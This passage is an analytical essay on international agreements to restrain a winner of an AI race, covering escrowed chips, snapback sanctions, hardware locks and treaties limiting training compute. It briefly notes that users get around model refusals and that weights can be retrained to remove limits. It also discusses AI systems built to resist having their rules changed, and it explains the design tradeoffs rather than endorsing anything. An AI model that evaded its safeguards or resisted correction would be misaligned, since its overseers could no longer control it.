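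Two years is a short time for such talks, given that the ban on biological weapons took four years from proposal to signature. The agreement would also need some way to stop the leading state from ignoring it, which the proposal does not provide. No governments have yet held a negotiation of this kind.

### Can a likely winner prove its restraint?

Patell and Guest examine a harder case, in which the United States is on course to gain a decisive strategic advantage alone. They ask how it could convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelming power to threaten their survival. They aim to protect the United States from a preventive attack.

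They identify two obstacles. The first is a power shift, which could make a penalty that looks enormous today trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. The second is a "type shift", a change in what the country wants. New people may take office, or the same people may want more once they can get it. Stimson's changes of mind about the atomic bomb suggest that rivals would be right to worry about such a change.

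Governments often try to prove their sincerity by paying a cost. Patell and Guest use a formal model to show why this fails if the cost is sunk, meaning that the state loses the money whatever it does later. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 2, and an aggressive America would gain 10 by using its advantage against its rival, while a restrained America would gain nothing. A restrained America would pay up to 2 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. An aggressive America would pay up to 12, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 10 later. The rival therefore learns nothing from any payment that a restrained America would make.

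A state can instead accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. In the same example, a penalty of 10 or more would deter even an aggressive America, and a restrained America would not incur it. The rival would not need to know which of the two it faced.

But a penalty that large is hard to find. The usual one is damage to a leader's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. Other governments would have lost most of their ability to retaliate. Patell and Guest think there would still be some reason to keep the promise, because ruling the world by force might be less attractive than prospering peacefully, but they doubt that this would be enough alone.

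Congress could make a first strike, an attack meant to prevent retaliation, harder to launch by insisting on being consulted beforehand. The requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and finish in an afternoon. Congress has not passed that bill or the later ones that Patell and Guest cite, and the president can still delay telling Congress about covert operations.

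Partial measures could still prevent a war if the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose the rival considers American domination four times as bad as a preventive war. It should attack only if it puts the chance of domination above 25 percent. If it sees a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that America will get it and an 80 percent chance that America would abuse it, the combined risk is 34 percent and it attacks. If diplomacy, new laws and reassuring appointments cut the chance of abuse to 50 percent, the combined risk falls to 21 percent and it waits. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a promise can be useful even if the rival doesn't fully believe it.

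### Deposits and closed options

A deposit would give the rival stronger assurance. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the depositor keeps its promise. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive winner could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips indefinitely. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

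The deposit would also have to keep its value if AI made the world much richer. Patell and Guest suggest prized historical artefacts, which AI cannot make more abundant, or a deposit that grows with the economy. The winner might take the deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Companies use escrow routinely, but no great power has put up a deposit on this scale to guarantee its own good behaviour. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today.

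A penalty could also take effect automatically. Under a 2015 resolution, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025 and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China disputed their validity. The mechanism worked as designed, at least formally, but Iran was much weaker than the countries enforcing it.

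The most ambitious designs, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the winner's option to attack. One way would be to build AI systems that refuse to help with an attack. AI companies already publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Patell and Guest would add respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications. This would take few resources, and a public rule that officials had to repeal openly would give some warning of a change.

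A rule against AI designing weapons would fall well short of a guarantee. Users regularly find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply retrain it to obey. A government might also refuse to buy a model with such limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems had followed the rule and that no secret system existed, which could mean tracking most of the large data centres in the country. Even an AI that never designed a weapon might invent a sensor or a material that made one possible.

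An AI that respects sovereignty could still help build a successor that does not. To prevent this, each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same rule. But developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this design would deliberately make that harder. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad rules permanent.

Weapons might be easier to limit than general AI. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that work only in defence. It would be hard for a machine to determine who had attacked first, especially if both sides were trying to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its location. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that stop unauthorised people from using them, but the government keeps the codes, so the locks don't restrict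 the government itself.

Limits could also be built into the chips that run AI. *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could report what the chip was doing or block forbidden work. In the stricter version, several states would have to sign any change to the rules, so none could change them alone, even for its own chips. The rules would expire after perhaps three months unless the states renewed them, so nobody could keep using an outdated set. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

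Chips that block violations of an agreement come closest to enforcing its terms against a winner, because the restrictions would be built into the winner's own machines. But nobody has built a version that rival governments would trust. Some commercial chips already have parts of the technology, but Aarne and Petrie expect those parts to be too insecure for this purpose. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. A country could also make unrestricted chips in secret.

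The stricter version would also let a state that learned how to defeat the locks race ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. If the chips only reported violations, the rivals could abandon the limits as soon as they learned of one. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that the hardware enforces.

### Preventing a single winner

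All these measures try to restrain a country that has already pulled ahead. Aarne and Petrie compare them with guarantees that would keep any country from getting too far ahead. The leader would prefer to promise restraint and keep its lead. The countries behind it have reason to insist early on a balance of power, because by the time an unforeseen technology threatens them, they may be too weak to object.

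Forethought suggests that two powers could grow at the same pace, with each retaliating if the other expanded too fast. This would work only if each could see what the other was doing, no single act of cheating could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar arrangement for nuclear missiles, which they verified with satellites and inspections. In 1972 they also limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, and Forethought worries that a country could assemble the decisive technology in secret.

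In a simple model by Aarne and Petrie, whether an agreement holds depends heavily on how quickly cheating is caught. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side, while losing the race and catastrophe are each worth 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and the first to cheat wins 75 percent of the time, cheating is worth 1.125 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. The agreement then holds if both sides put that risk above about 11 percent. If the cheat were certain to win, they would have to put it above 33 percent. If winning were worth 3 and the cheat won 75 percent of the time, they would have to put it above 56 percent. Fast inspection can reduce the cheat's chance of winning, but not the value a government places on victory.

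Joint development would give the rivals the same system at the same time. Forethought compares this to European countries merging their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly so that they would depend on one another too much to fight. Those mergers took decades among countries that were already allies. The United States and China have no shared project to build frontier AI, and if they started one, they would still have to decide who gave the AI orders.

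The two sides could also build a joint force to enforce their agreement. The American plans of 1946 ran into disagreement about who would give up power first, and an international force strong enough to restrain a superpower would tempt anyone who could capture it. Forethought hopes that a force run by jointly designed AI could resist capture and be easy for both sides to inspect. But engineers cannot yet make an AI follow its instructions reliably, let alone prove to a suspicious government that it will.

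The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop the race. It includes the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training any AI with more than a trillion trillion computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Smaller training runs would need approval and monitoring if they exceeded a hundredth of that limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

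Limits on computing would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one 81 times larger does today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better methods, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want to act early because once someone has trained a dangerous system, inspectors would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones.

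Existing chips would remain in place, so a country that left the treaty might resume the race quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a treaty does not exist, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Their treaty also defers a decision, since it leaves open how humanity should eventually use superintelligence. Unlike a race, it is meant to prevent anyone from settling that question alone in the meantime.

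### Terms that leave room for change

An agreement made this early will contain mistakes, so the parties need ways to correct it. The simplest is an expiry date. Forethought suggests a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth.

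A voiding clause would cancel a deal if one of the parties had seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known at the time. The parties could name a future AI model to decide whether that had happened. The clause considers what the party could have known because the loser of any gamble will regret it, and insurance would be worthless if regret were enough to cancel it. Courts already release people from contracts signed by mistake or under duress, but no court has let an AI model decide such a case on the broader grounds Forethought has in mind.

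Forethought also suggests capping the share of their future resources that people may commit, for example at 10 percent. In the surplus model, if a similar cap limited the winner to handing over a tenth of the total, each country would still get about 87 percent of the benefit of an equal split, because the first resources are worth far more to the loser than later ones. If the countries have the milder dislike of risk, each would get about 63 percent.

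O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* collects legal tools that let people fill in terms later, when they know more. In an option contract, a buyer might pay $100 now for the right to buy land for $5,000 within 30 days. A country could similarly buy the right to use the winner's AI on fixed terms. Other rules release people from a contract when events destroy its purpose. For example, a builder need not finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down. Treaties have a similar rule, but no country has ever won a court case by relying on it.

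The parties can also agree on a standard and leave open how it applies. In a New York case, the court upheld a publishing contract that required "due professional skill and competence", because the book trade had recognised standards. Another court refused to enforce a promise to use "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because it had nothing to measure those efforts against. A promise to use superintelligence fairly would have the same defect, because there is no established practice to judge fairness by.

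When parties dispute a standard, someone has to interpret it. Large construction projects often have a dispute board, usually three neutral experts whom the parties choose at the start. An AI agreement could appoint one before anyone knew which side would need its help. Businesses have used all these tools for years, but usually where courts could enforce the agreements. If the winner of an AI race ignored the board, its members could object but couldn't force the winner to comply.

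An agreement's exit terms matter as much as its original limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight arms control and environmental agreements and finds that none defines when its purpose has been met. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

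Finke recommends that a treaty limiting AI training have a first period of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. Finke includes the withdrawal clause in case an outsider catches up, but a member that thought it could win the race might use it too.

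### What renegotiation costs

Suppose two equally strong countries split 100 evenly and agree to renegotiate in ten years. By then, one of them could seize 90 by force, at a cost of 5 to each side. Fighting would leave the stronger country with 85 and the weaker one with 5, so neither will accept less than that. If they evenly split the 10 they save by not fighting, the new terms will be 90 and 10. The first agreement therefore protects the weaker country for only ten years, after which the terms favor the stronger one. Forethought adds that both sides might start racing again before the deadline to improve their positions.

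O'Keefe proposes deciding in advance what happens if the talks fail. If failure meant the stronger country had to pay the weaker one 40, each would end up with 45, so they would agree to 50 each instead. This works only if the stronger country cannot avoid paying or take the money back. Otherwise the split returns to 90 for the stronger country and 10 for the weaker one.

The default matters even without a payment. Under Finke's plan, the limits lapse unless the members agree to extend them, so a country that had found better training methods could refuse and resume the race. If the limits instead stayed in force until the members agreed to lift them, that country would have to bargain with the others to lift them. But then one stubborn member could keep a harmful limit in place for decades. That risk seems worth taking for a ban on attacking each other, but less clearly so for a technical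 limit on training.

### Sorting the decisions

Suppose the United States and China begin talks when America has a 70 percent chance of winning the race and China could still seriously damage the American programme. For each decision, they can ask whether the winner could settle it alone, and whether they would choose better if they knew more.

| Decision | Could the winner close it alone? | Would waiting improve the choice? | What to do |
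|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the winner may attack or disarm the loser | Yes | Little | Forbid it now |
| The loser's minimum share of the gains | Yes | Little | Fix it now, at 10 percent for example |
| Which new technologies count as a threat | Yes | Yes | Appoint a joint panel now |
| When to relax limits on training | Yes | Yes | Agree who decides, and keep the limits until they do |
| How each country spends its own share | No, if the minimum is secure | Yes | Wait |
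| Who should eventually own other star systems | No, if nobody may launch without wide approval | Yes | Wait, but agree on the launch rule now |

The minimum share would probably cause the most argument. It would give America 90 percent if it won and 10 percent if it lost, or 66 percent on average. A government that wanted only the largest expected share would prefer the race, which offers it 70 percent. A government with even the milder risk aversion assumed in the surplus model would accept the deal. China would gain whether or not it was risk-averse, since its average share would rise from 30 to 34 percent. In return, it could offer to refrain from sabotage.

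The joint panel needs inspectors as well as a seat for each side. If China's members could not inspect American data centres, they would have to vote based only on what the Americans chose to show them. The two governments would therefore have to agree on inspectors while both still had a reason to let them in, and at the same time agree on something valuable that each would forfeit if it shut them out.
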